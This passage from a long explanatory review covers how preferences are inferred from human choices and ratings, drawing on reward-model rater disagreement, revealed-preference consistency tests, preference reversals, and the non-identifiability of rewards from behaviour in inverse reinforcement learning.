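They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rating errors. This is plausible, since people who want a short answer and people who want a thorough one can both be right. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the responses. They also compared answers from different people without asking anyone the same question twice, so they couldn't check whether some raters might have changed their minds about length a week later.

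Standard reward models are poor at detecting these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's scores separated divisive pairs from agreed ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. Distributional models trained on every answer, including how strong each preference was, reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, a clear improvement, though they still miss many divisive pairs. Language models acting as judges were no more likely to withhold a verdict when raters disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner for 74 per cent of divisive pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones.

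Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked whether it matters who the raters are. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each MultiPref pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. These conflicts could reflect a lasting difference between experts and the crowd, or chance. If all four raters waver evenly between two responses and each group happens to be unanimous, the groups will contradict each other half the time. The two experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of all pairs, so knowing that a rater is an expert reveals little about that rater's taste.

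Jha found that six language models ranked in the same order whichever group was used to rank them. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86 per cent chance that at least one would change rank between groups. Averages can hide a lot of disagreement, but reward models are trained on individual labels, so Jha recommends recording who gave each one.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters of model-written text agreed barely more often than chance. One rater favoured the models that reason before writing in 70 to 80 per cent of comparisons on most qualities, while another preferred them overall in only 37 per cent. The qualities that best predicted overall choice also differed between raters, which suggests that raters weighed them differently. But raters may have picked a favourite first and then scored its qualities to match.

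Disagreement may also mean that an item is difficult. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The paper interprets the disagreement as a sign of difficulty, partly because a language model used as a judge also did worse on the items where the five disagreed.

### When the analyst knows who said what

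Group methods in decision analysis avoid the identification problem by keeping everyone's examples separate. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2011), in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression*, find the necessary and possible preferences of each member, then check whether each preference holds for all members or only for some. For the couple, suppose the first partner has said only that R is better than S, and the second only that P is better than Q:

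| Preference | First partner (light) | Second partner (quiet) |
|---|---|---|
| S over P | Necessary | Necessary |
| (1, 3, 1) over (2, 1, 1) | Necessary | Possible |
| (1, 3, 2) over (3, 1, 2) | Necessary | Impossible |

The second row is the most useful to the couple because the first partner is committed to the light flat and nothing the second partner has said rules it out. Only the third row contains a real conflict. In larger groups, the analyst can also look for coalitions whose examples all fit a single value function.

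If the group still needs one ranking, Kadziński and colleagues choose a compromise function that puts a larger gap between two alternatives when more members necessarily prefer the first. One set of members counts as more than another only if it contains the other. An agreement among Ann, Ben and Cara therefore carries more weight than one between Ann and Ben, but not automatically more than one between Dan and Eve. The method sets no target for pairs on which members have opposite necessary preferences, such as the one in the third row. The function still gives both flats a value, so their order depends on what the members said about other flats.

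Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn from behaviour why people differ. Their method starts with a list of relevant values. From demonstrations and comparisons, it learns how well each action serves each value and how much weight each agent gives that value. An agent's reward for an action is the weighted sum of these scores. They test the method on a simulated team of firefighters and on route choice in a network based on Shanghai's roads. The road network is a hard case because the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it gives little evidence of which quality matters more.

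This method can represent a couple who agree on what counts as quiet but differ on how much it matters. If one partner minds traffic and the other minds neighbours, they mean different things by quiet. With a shared measure of quiet, that would wrongly appear as a difference in how much quiet matters to each of them.

### Finding groups does not weigh them

An analyst who knows that 60 people want light and 40 want quiet still has to decide which flat to recommend. A majority vote favours the light flat, the Borda count may favour the quiet one, and either could have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average does. This lower weighting hurts the students who need the grant, but it may also protect a population from a few fanatics.

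Shirali and colleagues argue for the average, and show that an analyst can recover it from comparisons if someone from every group judges each pair. Suppose one partner chooses the light flat at odds of e² to 1, a difference in value of 2, and the other chooses the quiet flat at odds of e to 1, a difference of 1. The odds that both choose the light flat, rather than both choosing the quiet one, are then e² / e, or about 2.7 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 1, which is the sum of the two differences, 2 − 1, and so twice their average. The analyst can therefore train on the unanimous answers alone. In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. But it means discarding every comparison on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three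 groups, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the average must also discard these comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that one partner's unit of value is worth as much as the other's, but careful choices look the same as strong preferences. If the quiet-loving partner became twice as consistent, their apparent difference would rise from 1 to 2 and cancel out the other's, although neither would care any more or less. An average of fitted values therefore gives more influence to people who choose more consistently.

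Shirali and colleagues call the choice of weights "inherently a social and policy question", and note that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Weights are often unnecessary, because a letting agent can send different clients to different flats. But a couple who want to live together need a single answer, and so does a company deciding which requests its chatbot should refuse. When the conflict comes from one person's changing circumstances, the two sides are easier to weigh, because that person can estimate how many days a week they will work from home.

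## Do people have stable preferences before they are asked?

Someone who wants light near work and quiet elsewhere has a rule, even if an analyst needs several questions to find it. But a person who has never wondered whether light matters more than quiet may have no rule yet, and may make one up while answering. An analyst can fit a value function to either person's answers, but the function can be right or wrong about what the person preferred before the questions began only if they already had a preference.

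Economists and machine learning researchers usually assume that people have stable preferences before they are asked. Hüllermeier and Słowiński write that a learning program aims at a presumed "ground truth", the process that generated the data. They contrast this with the school of decision aiding associated with Słowiński himself and with Bernard Roy, who developed the ELECTRE methods. This school assumes that preferences "do not pre-exist" in the decision maker's mind. The analyst and the decision maker build them together, using the fitted model to help the decision maker think rather than to describe what they already thought.

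The two sides expect different things from the same interview:

| Observation | If preferences already exist | If questioning builds them |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst repeats a question | Same answer, apart from slips | The answer may change until the person has settled on a view |
| The analyst asks about the same options in another form | Same order | The order can depend on the form |
| An irrelevant number comes before the question | No effect | The number can shift the answer, and later answers may follow |
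| Later answers compared with early ones | About equally consistent | More consistent |

Both sides expect the final answers to be fairly orderly, so consistency alone can't show which is right. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used the term "coherent arbitrariness" for cases where people start from an arbitrary value and then respond sensibly to changes. For example, a tenant who arbitrarily values one flat at €900 a month may still reasonably offer €950 for a slightly brighter one.

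### The economists' test

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases. If a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they show that they like the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have cost less, they show that they strictly prefer the first, because they could have had the other bundle and something more.

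These comparisons can form chains. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if a chain of them leads from the first to the second. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if bundle xⁱ is revealed preferred to bundle xʲ, then

pʲ · xʲ ≤ pʲ · xⁱ,

where pʲ · x is the cost of a bundle at the prices the person faced when buying xʲ. In other words, when they bought the less preferred bundle, the preferred one must not have been cheaper.

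Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function under which every purchase was the best the person could afford. Because the function doesn't have to be additive, this test is much more lenient than UTA. If a person fails it, no such function, additive or not, can explain their choices.

Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears. In the first week, an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

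| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5, bought | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5, bought |

Each week, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and kept 1 in change. Each bundle is therefore strictly preferred to the other, which violates the axiom.

Few people pass perfectly, so economists measure how badly they fail. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest number *e* for which multiplying every budget by *e* removes the violations. The shopper's first and second purchases each reveal a strict preference only if 5*e* is greater than 4. At *e* = 0.8, 5*e* equals 4 and the conflict disappears, so the shopper's index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper would score 1.

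The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest consistent subset of choices, here one out of two. An integer program can find this subset. A third measure, the money pump index, measures how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. A trader who bought each bundle in the week it cost 4 and sold it to the shopper in the week they were willing to pay 5 would make 2 in total, or a fifth of the shopper's spending.

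These measures can disagree. If the shopper makes 23 other purchases that cause no further violations, the efficiency index stays at 0.8, but the Houtman-Maks index rises to 24 out of 25. A shopper with many trivial violations can have a high efficiency index and a low Houtman-Maks index. None of the measures shows why a violation occurred. Perhaps the pears were riper in the week they cost more, which would make both purchases sensible.

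### How consistent are people with money at stake?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 Dutch adults from a representative panel. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by picking a spot on a line whose slope set the exchange rate between the accounts. The computer then chose one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it picked one round, and the participant earned €0.25 for each point that counted in that round.

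Choi and colleagues found that participants averaged 0.881 on the efficiency index, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who picked spots at random. On average, 22.4 of a participant's 25 choices were consistent with one another, so removing two or three choices was usually enough to eliminate the inconsistencies. Only 22.8 per cent of participants had no violations. People aged 16 to 34 averaged 0.920 on the index, and those over 65 averaged 0.843.

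These figures are weaker evidence for stable preferences than they look, because a person can score 1 by following a silly rule. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, even when blue points cost more than red ones, is perfectly consistent. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, their colours should not matter. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733. Adding data can never raise the index, but a large part of this fall must come from people who put more points in the more expensive account, which no attitude to risk can justify. Choi and colleagues also warn that people may adopt simple rules to cope with a complex task, in which case their choices may not reveal their actual preferences.

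Among people with similar income, education and family circumstances, those who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency in this game had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. Choi and colleagues see this as evidence of a general ability to make decisions.

A newer study makes that harder to believe. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 22 choices that each of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain made in a similar game with records of the same customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months.

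| | Dutch panel, game | Chinese shoppers, game | Same shoppers, supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| No violations | 22.8% | 28.2% | 15.5% |

The shoppers' average consistency scores in the game and the supermarket were almost the same, but the correlation between them was close to zero, so customers who were very consistent in the game were no more likely to be consistent about meat and vegetables. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, consistency in choices about risk, food and sharing money was correlated, at between 0.25 and 0.41. Consistency therefore seems to carry over between similar on-screen tasks, but not from those tasks to supermarket shopping.

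Chen and colleagues also tested whose choices differed from chance. For each person, they kept the budgets, shuffled that person's spending shares among them 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled data scored better than the real data. By this test, 77 per cent of the customers were maximising something in the game, but only 23 per cent were doing so in the supermarket.

The other 77 per cent may still have had settled tastes in food. Someone who spends roughly 60 per cent of their food budget on meat every month, whatever the prices, has a very stable habit, but the test may class that person as random because shuffling such similar shares changes little. Monthly records also leave out guests, holidays and what was already in the freezer. Chen and colleagues found that consistency in the shop varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. In the game, it depended partly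 on learning from round to round, as the constructive view predicts, but people may have been learning how the game worked rather than what they wanted.

### Cycles that recur

Slips should scatter in all directions. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce inconsistencies that did not. He used five lotteries that run from a small chance of a large prize to a larger chance of a smaller one. In a version with prices updated to 2007, they are:

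| Lottery | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is easy to ignore. Someone who ignores it picks the larger prize from each neighbouring pair, and so prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chance between a and e is too large to ignore, so the same person picks e over a, which completes a cycle.

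Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers showed this tendency. Those eight made each of the ten comparisons 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever lottery they chose more than half the time. He reported statistically significant cycles for five of the eight.

This result has been disputed ever since. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in the statistical test and could confirm only one of the five cases. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine a student whose adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library for 20 of 30 meetings, the library over the coffee shop for 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre for 20 of 30. These majority choices form a cycle, but the adviser is just choosing whichever place is nearer, and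 she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on any given day. The cycle appears only when the student combines the choices from all three days without recording the day of each one.

If people always have a ranking but the ranking can change, the choice probabilities for any three options must satisfy

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. Someone who chooses a over b and b over c nine times out of ten, but a over c only seven times out of ten, gets 1.1 and fails, even though their majority choices rank a above b and b above c.

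By this standard, Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of lotteries: Tversky's, one with equal average winnings, and one with prizes such as film rentals. Only one person violated the condition, in both sets with cash prizes.

However, someone can pass the test without always having a ranking. A person who follows a real cycle a third of the time and otherwise tosses a coin would choose a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time each, like the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data. Similarly, Rubinstein and Segal (2012) note that some random ways of choosing rarely produce cycles among three options, so a low number of cycles does not show that a person has fixed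 preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

The most recent reanalysis, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), covers Tversky's data and four replications, and finds more intransitivity. In one of its models, people weigh the difference in chance between two lotteries against the difference in prize, rather than giving each lottery its own value. Depending on how they weigh these differences, their choices can form cycles. Among the 77 people in the three replications that did not select their participants, models that break both Tversky's majority rule and the inequality above best described 19. The studies differed a great deal, with 11 such people out of 30 in one and none among the 18 whom Regenwetter and colleagues tested.

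The cycles were also predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used other choices by the same people to predict who would violate the majority rule. A model with such violations fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but for only 4 of the other 31. Random slips would not produce that difference. A preference that varies like the adviser's might produce it, so the result shows that the inconsistency has a pattern but leaves open whether each choice came from a ranking. Tversky designed these lotteries to produce cycles, so a quarter is probably much too high an estimate for ordinary choices.

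### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Preference reversals are a more direct challenge, because the options stay the same and only the form of the question changes. Experimenters have often used a pair of bets like this one:

- The safer bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 in 36 of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 in 36 of losing $1.50.

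Both bets pay about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.80 and the riskier one at $5. They have chosen the bet they say is worth less, so no single value for each bet can fit both the choice and the prices.

The first experiments used college students, but Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the test with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals, including for bets that lose money on average. They suggest that a question about money draws attention to the amounts in a bet, while a choice draws more attention to the chances.

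Someone who believes in stable values can reply that pricing errors may not be symmetric. The safer bet can't be worth more than $4, so a careless price for it will mostly be too low, while a careless price for the riskier bet could be as high as $16. A person with a stable, slight preference for the safer bet would therefore often name a higher price for the riskier one. This may explain some of the reversals, but if so, the form of the question still determines which bet appears better. An analyst would recommend the safer bet to this person if they learned from choices, but the riskier bet if they learned from prices.

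Language models show the same pattern. The LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) reports 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using 28 pairs of gambles. The models often chose the safer gamble but valued the riskier one more highly in a separate session. Their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. This is weak evidence about people, since the models may have learned the pattern from human writing. It matters more for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, because scoring responses one at a time and choosing between them may produce different rankings.

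Researchers disagree about how much of this reflects taste. In 2024, Ryan Oprea offered people "mirrors" of lotteries, which pay the lottery's average for certain. The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $20 pays $2, but is described in a more complicated way. People misjudged the mirrors in much the same way as they misjudge lotteries, and Oprea concluded that the usual patterns come from complexity and have little to do with attitudes to risk. Wakker (2025) replies that the results support the standard theories, and that complexity helps to explain why people overweight small chances and dislike losses. Neither doubts that the patterns are irrational. If Oprea is right, a fitted utility curve partly reflects difficulty with arithmetic, and describing the options more clearly could change the curve.

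### Prices from an arbitrary number

The best-known evidence that people make up their valuations on the spot comes from the 2003 experiments of Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. Participants turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy various products for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. People with higher digits stated higher prices. If an unrelated number can change what a product is worth to someone, that person presumably had no firm value for it beforehand.

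This effect has not held up well. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the manipulation, measuring the most people would pay and the least they would accept. The effects were very weak for common market goods and absent for simple lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications. They note that arbitrary numbers reliably shift people's estimates of facts but have had inconsistent effects on the prices people will pay. Across several dozen studies, the effect on prices is moderate and smaller than it first appeared. Anchoring is therefore poor support for the claim that valuations are arbitrary, though it is still a reason to keep stray numbers out of a questionnaire.

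### Familiar goods and unfamiliar trade-offs

No experiment described here separates one person's inconsistencies into random slips, patterns and effects of the question, and percentages from such different designs can't be added up, so only a rough judgment is possible. In the budget games, violations were mostly few and wasted little of the budget, which fits random slips around a fairly stable way of choosing. Patterned cycles seem to affect a minority of people and to need carefully chosen options. The form of the question has large effects when it changes what people attend to, as when they price options instead of choosing between them, or when an analyst splits one criterion into two and the weights shift. Showing people an irrelevant number has a much smaller effect.

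Both sides could therefore be right about different choices. Someone who has eaten fruit for years may have a settled taste for pears but no experience of judging how many minutes of commuting a brighter kitchen is worth. If so, revealed preference suits everyday purchases, and the constructive view suits the large, rare and complicated decisions that people bring to a decision analyst.

This is plausible, but familiarity fits the evidence imperfectly. The casino's customers knew about gambling and still reversed their preferences. The anchoring replication found a slightly larger effect for ordinary goods than for lotteries. Chen and colleagues could distinguish more people's choices from random ones when those people played an artificial game than when they bought groceries at their own supermarket, although unrecorded influences probably account for much of that difference.

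People may have some parts of a preference before they are asked, but not others. The decision maker surely already preferred flat Z, with top scores on everything, to flat V, with the lowest. They probably also knew that they wanted both quiet and light. But they may not have had a rate of exchange between the two, which a value function requires. Similarly, the student who wanted a sports car knew that faster was better, but had probably never thought about paying €1,000 for a fifth of a second.

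An analyst can test this by asking half of a group of clients the questions in one order and the other half in reverse. If preferences already exist, the models inferred from the two halves should be similar, apart from noise. If the models differ but are equally consistent, the order of the questions created part of the preference.

The result would also affect how to treat a contradiction between an early answer and a late one. The early answer is better evidence if the client had a settled preference and grew tired, but the late answer is better evidence if the client was still working out what they wanted. In that second case, the early answer was not a mistake when the client gave it.

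## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes by watching behaviour?

Even if someone has settled preferences, an observer must still work out which of their choices express those preferences and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can settle this, and that choosing the simplest explanation does not help either.

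### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their argument splits a person into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, habits, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

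p(R) = π.

The observer has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Such observers can predict everything the person will do, so they would learn nothing new by watching longer.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always produce the policy. The behaviour of the smoker who wishes to quit is therefore consistent with a love of cigarettes, health or stamp collecting, given a suitable planner for each. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent plans in a known way, so watching it in different environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward. When the planner is unknown, new environments need not help,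 because the planner can ignore the reward in those too.

This matters for a program that has to act for the person. The program's regret is the value it loses compared with the best it could have done. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever the program does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the program must choose between two flats, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is better. Picking the wrong one loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever flat is better, and any other strategy does worse in one of the two cases. A program with a good guess about the planner can expect to do better than this worst case, but the guess has to come from something other than the person's behaviour.

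### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They construct three very simple pairs of planner and reward, which they call degenerate. The first three rows below show these pairs for the smoker, and the fourth shows the explanation most people would give.

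| Planner | Reward | What the smoker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | To do anything except what they do |
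| Gives in to cravings | More for health than for cigarettes | To quit |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, including the smoker's expressions of regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first three are simple by comparing them with the behaviour itself. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour, because adding the short instruction "apply this planner to this reward" turns the pair into the behaviour. And a program that already contains the behaviour needs only a short addition to build a degenerate pair. Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour has 1,000,000 bits, the instruction has 100 and the addition has 200. Then every pair that fits has at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair has at most 1,000,200. If the fourth explanation needs 1,010,000 bits, a rule that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit makes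 it at least 2^9,800 times less probable than any of the degenerate pairs.

A second result is that for any pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour, there is another pair, about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add little to the length of the program. An assistant that picked the wrong pair would try to bring about whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

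The steps of the argument are not equally secure:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any behaviour under some planner | Theorem |
| Some reward gives any strategy at least half the largest possible regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" description languages |
| A pair and its reversal are about equally simple | Proved under the same condition |
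| The pair people would endorse is clearly more complex | Conjecture |

The condition on languages is necessary because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language could be designed so that the program for the smoker's true preferences and planner is the single character "0" and the programs for all other pairs are enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open problem, and how short those expressions must be remains a matter of judgment.

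They support the conjecture with three informal arguments. First, a pair that people would endorse has to include the strength of each bias in each situation, and so account for why, for example, an arbitrary number seemed to shift the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Second, the pair has to reflect one view of what is rational where people disagree. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating wants from errors.

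This is the weakest step. If people do act by applying one planner to one reward, the shortest description of their behaviour may well contain that pair. The pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs and the reversal, so simplicity still would not single it out.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Penalising only complex rewards favours the reward of 0, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes all three, but a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest could still meet this requirement.

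### Unlimited data and computation

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion informally. Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

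Accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't show which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. A program with a perfectly accurate model of a person can imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a model of their mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to drop. Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought". Such a model is probably no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour, and a program cannot learn it by predicting behaviour better, since a lookup table of what the person does in every situation already predicts perfectly.

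Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, so a simple error model is roughly right for driving, but not for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might help with these harder cases, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined, as the constructive view of preferences would suggest.

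Both arguments raise a problem when a program is supposed to help people get what they want, but not when it only has to predict what they do, because the greedy explanation works as well for prediction as any other that fits.

### What people assume about each other

People constantly infer each other's wants from behaviour, and often agree. Most people who hear about the smoker will think the smoker wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree, they must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and no observer can derive them from behaviour alone.

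Their example is a poker player with a full house of kings and tens. Bob, her opponent, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could settle which she wants only if she wants the same thing in both games and acts sensibly on what she knows. These are very safe assumptions about most poker players, and a program could be given them too.

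So the theorem shows that the preferences we infer depend partly on assumptions that need their own defence, not that inferring preferences is hopeless. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend, such as the assumption that people do not systematically pursue what they hate. Others are harder, such as an assumption about whether a strict dieter's morning plans or evening meals express the real preference.

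The most common assumption is that people are close to rational. This excludes the anti-greedy planner, which always does as badly as it can, but not the greedy one. If the smoker wants to do exactly what they do, their behaviour is already perfect, so an observer who wants to attribute as few mistakes as possible will conclude that the smoker likes smoking. The observer therefore also needs an assumption about what people are likely to want.

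### Learning the planner from data

Choices made with a known bias can reveal more about preferences than rational choices do. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a rational walker avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, so only the optimist's path shows which reward is larger. This gives researchers a reason to try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it.

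*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a student who begins a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A program that assumed the student was impatient might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

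One way to avoid choosing a bias in advance is to represent the planner by a neural network that takes a description of an environment and a reward, and returns behaviour. The program can adjust the network until its output matches the person's behaviour, then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward instead. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this method needs additional assumptions. One is that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, since a perfect planner behaves the same as a perfectly perverse planner with the reward reversed. The method therefore also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the program knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. In the second case, the program learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the reward in the others.

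Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid, some impatient, some short-sighted, and some too confident or too cautious about slipping into a bad square. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong planner. But the network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the gain, even when the program was given some of the rewards. An exact model of rational planning worked better, despite being slightly wrong about the agent. The researchers conclude that programs will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

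Better networks may have reduced the approximation error since 2019, but the assumptions are still needed. Shah and colleagues themselves call the first assumption strong, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Knowing the reward in some tasks is more plausible, since a chess player, for example, presumably wants to win. But what a program learns about how someone plans at chess may not apply to how they choose a flat.

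### When the model is slightly wrong

Nobody has an exact model of a human planner, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Researchers have tried to improve the models by adding detail or by learning from data, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much error they have to remove. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences.

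An observer may assume a different model from the one that produces a person's behaviour, and infer a reward that would explain the behaviour under the assumed model. How far can this reward be from the true one, on a scale from 0 (both rank all possible policies in the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways)?

| What the observer gets slightly wrong | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The behaviour itself, for any continuous model | None: the error can come arbitrarily close to 1 |
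| How much the person discounts the future | None better than 0.5 |
| How actions affect the environment | None better than 0.5 |
| The noise parameter β in the Boltzmann model | Error of 0, however wrong β is |

The second row covers all the standard models, and it holds however close the two discount rates are. Suppose an action loses 1,970 units of reward now and gains 2,000 next month. Someone who values next month's rewards at 99 per cent of today's would take the action, because the gain is worth 1,980 to them. At 98 per cent the gain is worth only 1,960, so they would refuse. If the person's true rate is 98 per cent but the observer assumes 99, the observer has to explain the refusal by inferring a larger loss or a smaller gain than the true one. An even smaller difference between the rates would lead to the same mistake if the loss and the gain were large enough.

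False beliefs about the environment work similarly. A gamble to win or lose 1,000 is worth 10 on average if the chance of winning is 50.5 per cent, and −10 if it is 49.5 per cent.

The first row is less alarming than it looks. Someone with a β of 10 chooses the quiet flat 50.25 per cent of the time if quiet is worth 0.001 more to them than light, and 49.75 per cent of the time if light is worth 0.001 more. The two opposite preferences differ by only half a percentage point in behaviour. Skalse and Abate's measure counts confusing them as a total error because it ignores how strong preferences are, but in practice the person would hardly mind the mistake.

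These are also worst-case guarantees. The proofs about discounting and the environment use rewards in which large amounts nearly cancel out, and real preferences may rarely look like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards, or using a weaker measure of error, might give better guarantees, as long as the true reward is not excluded. They still conclude that researchers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the rewards it produces.

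A milder 2026 result, from Villin and colleagues, concerns an expert who behaves, in every environment, as if pursuing a reward close to the true one. The expert may have misunderstood the task slightly, or may choose more randomly than the observer assumes. More demonstrations then make the estimate of the reward more precise but can't remove its bias, which is at most proportional to what the expert loses through the mistake. If the mistake concerns β, the bound grows with the square of the error, so it is four times as large for a 20 per cent error as for a 10 per cent error.

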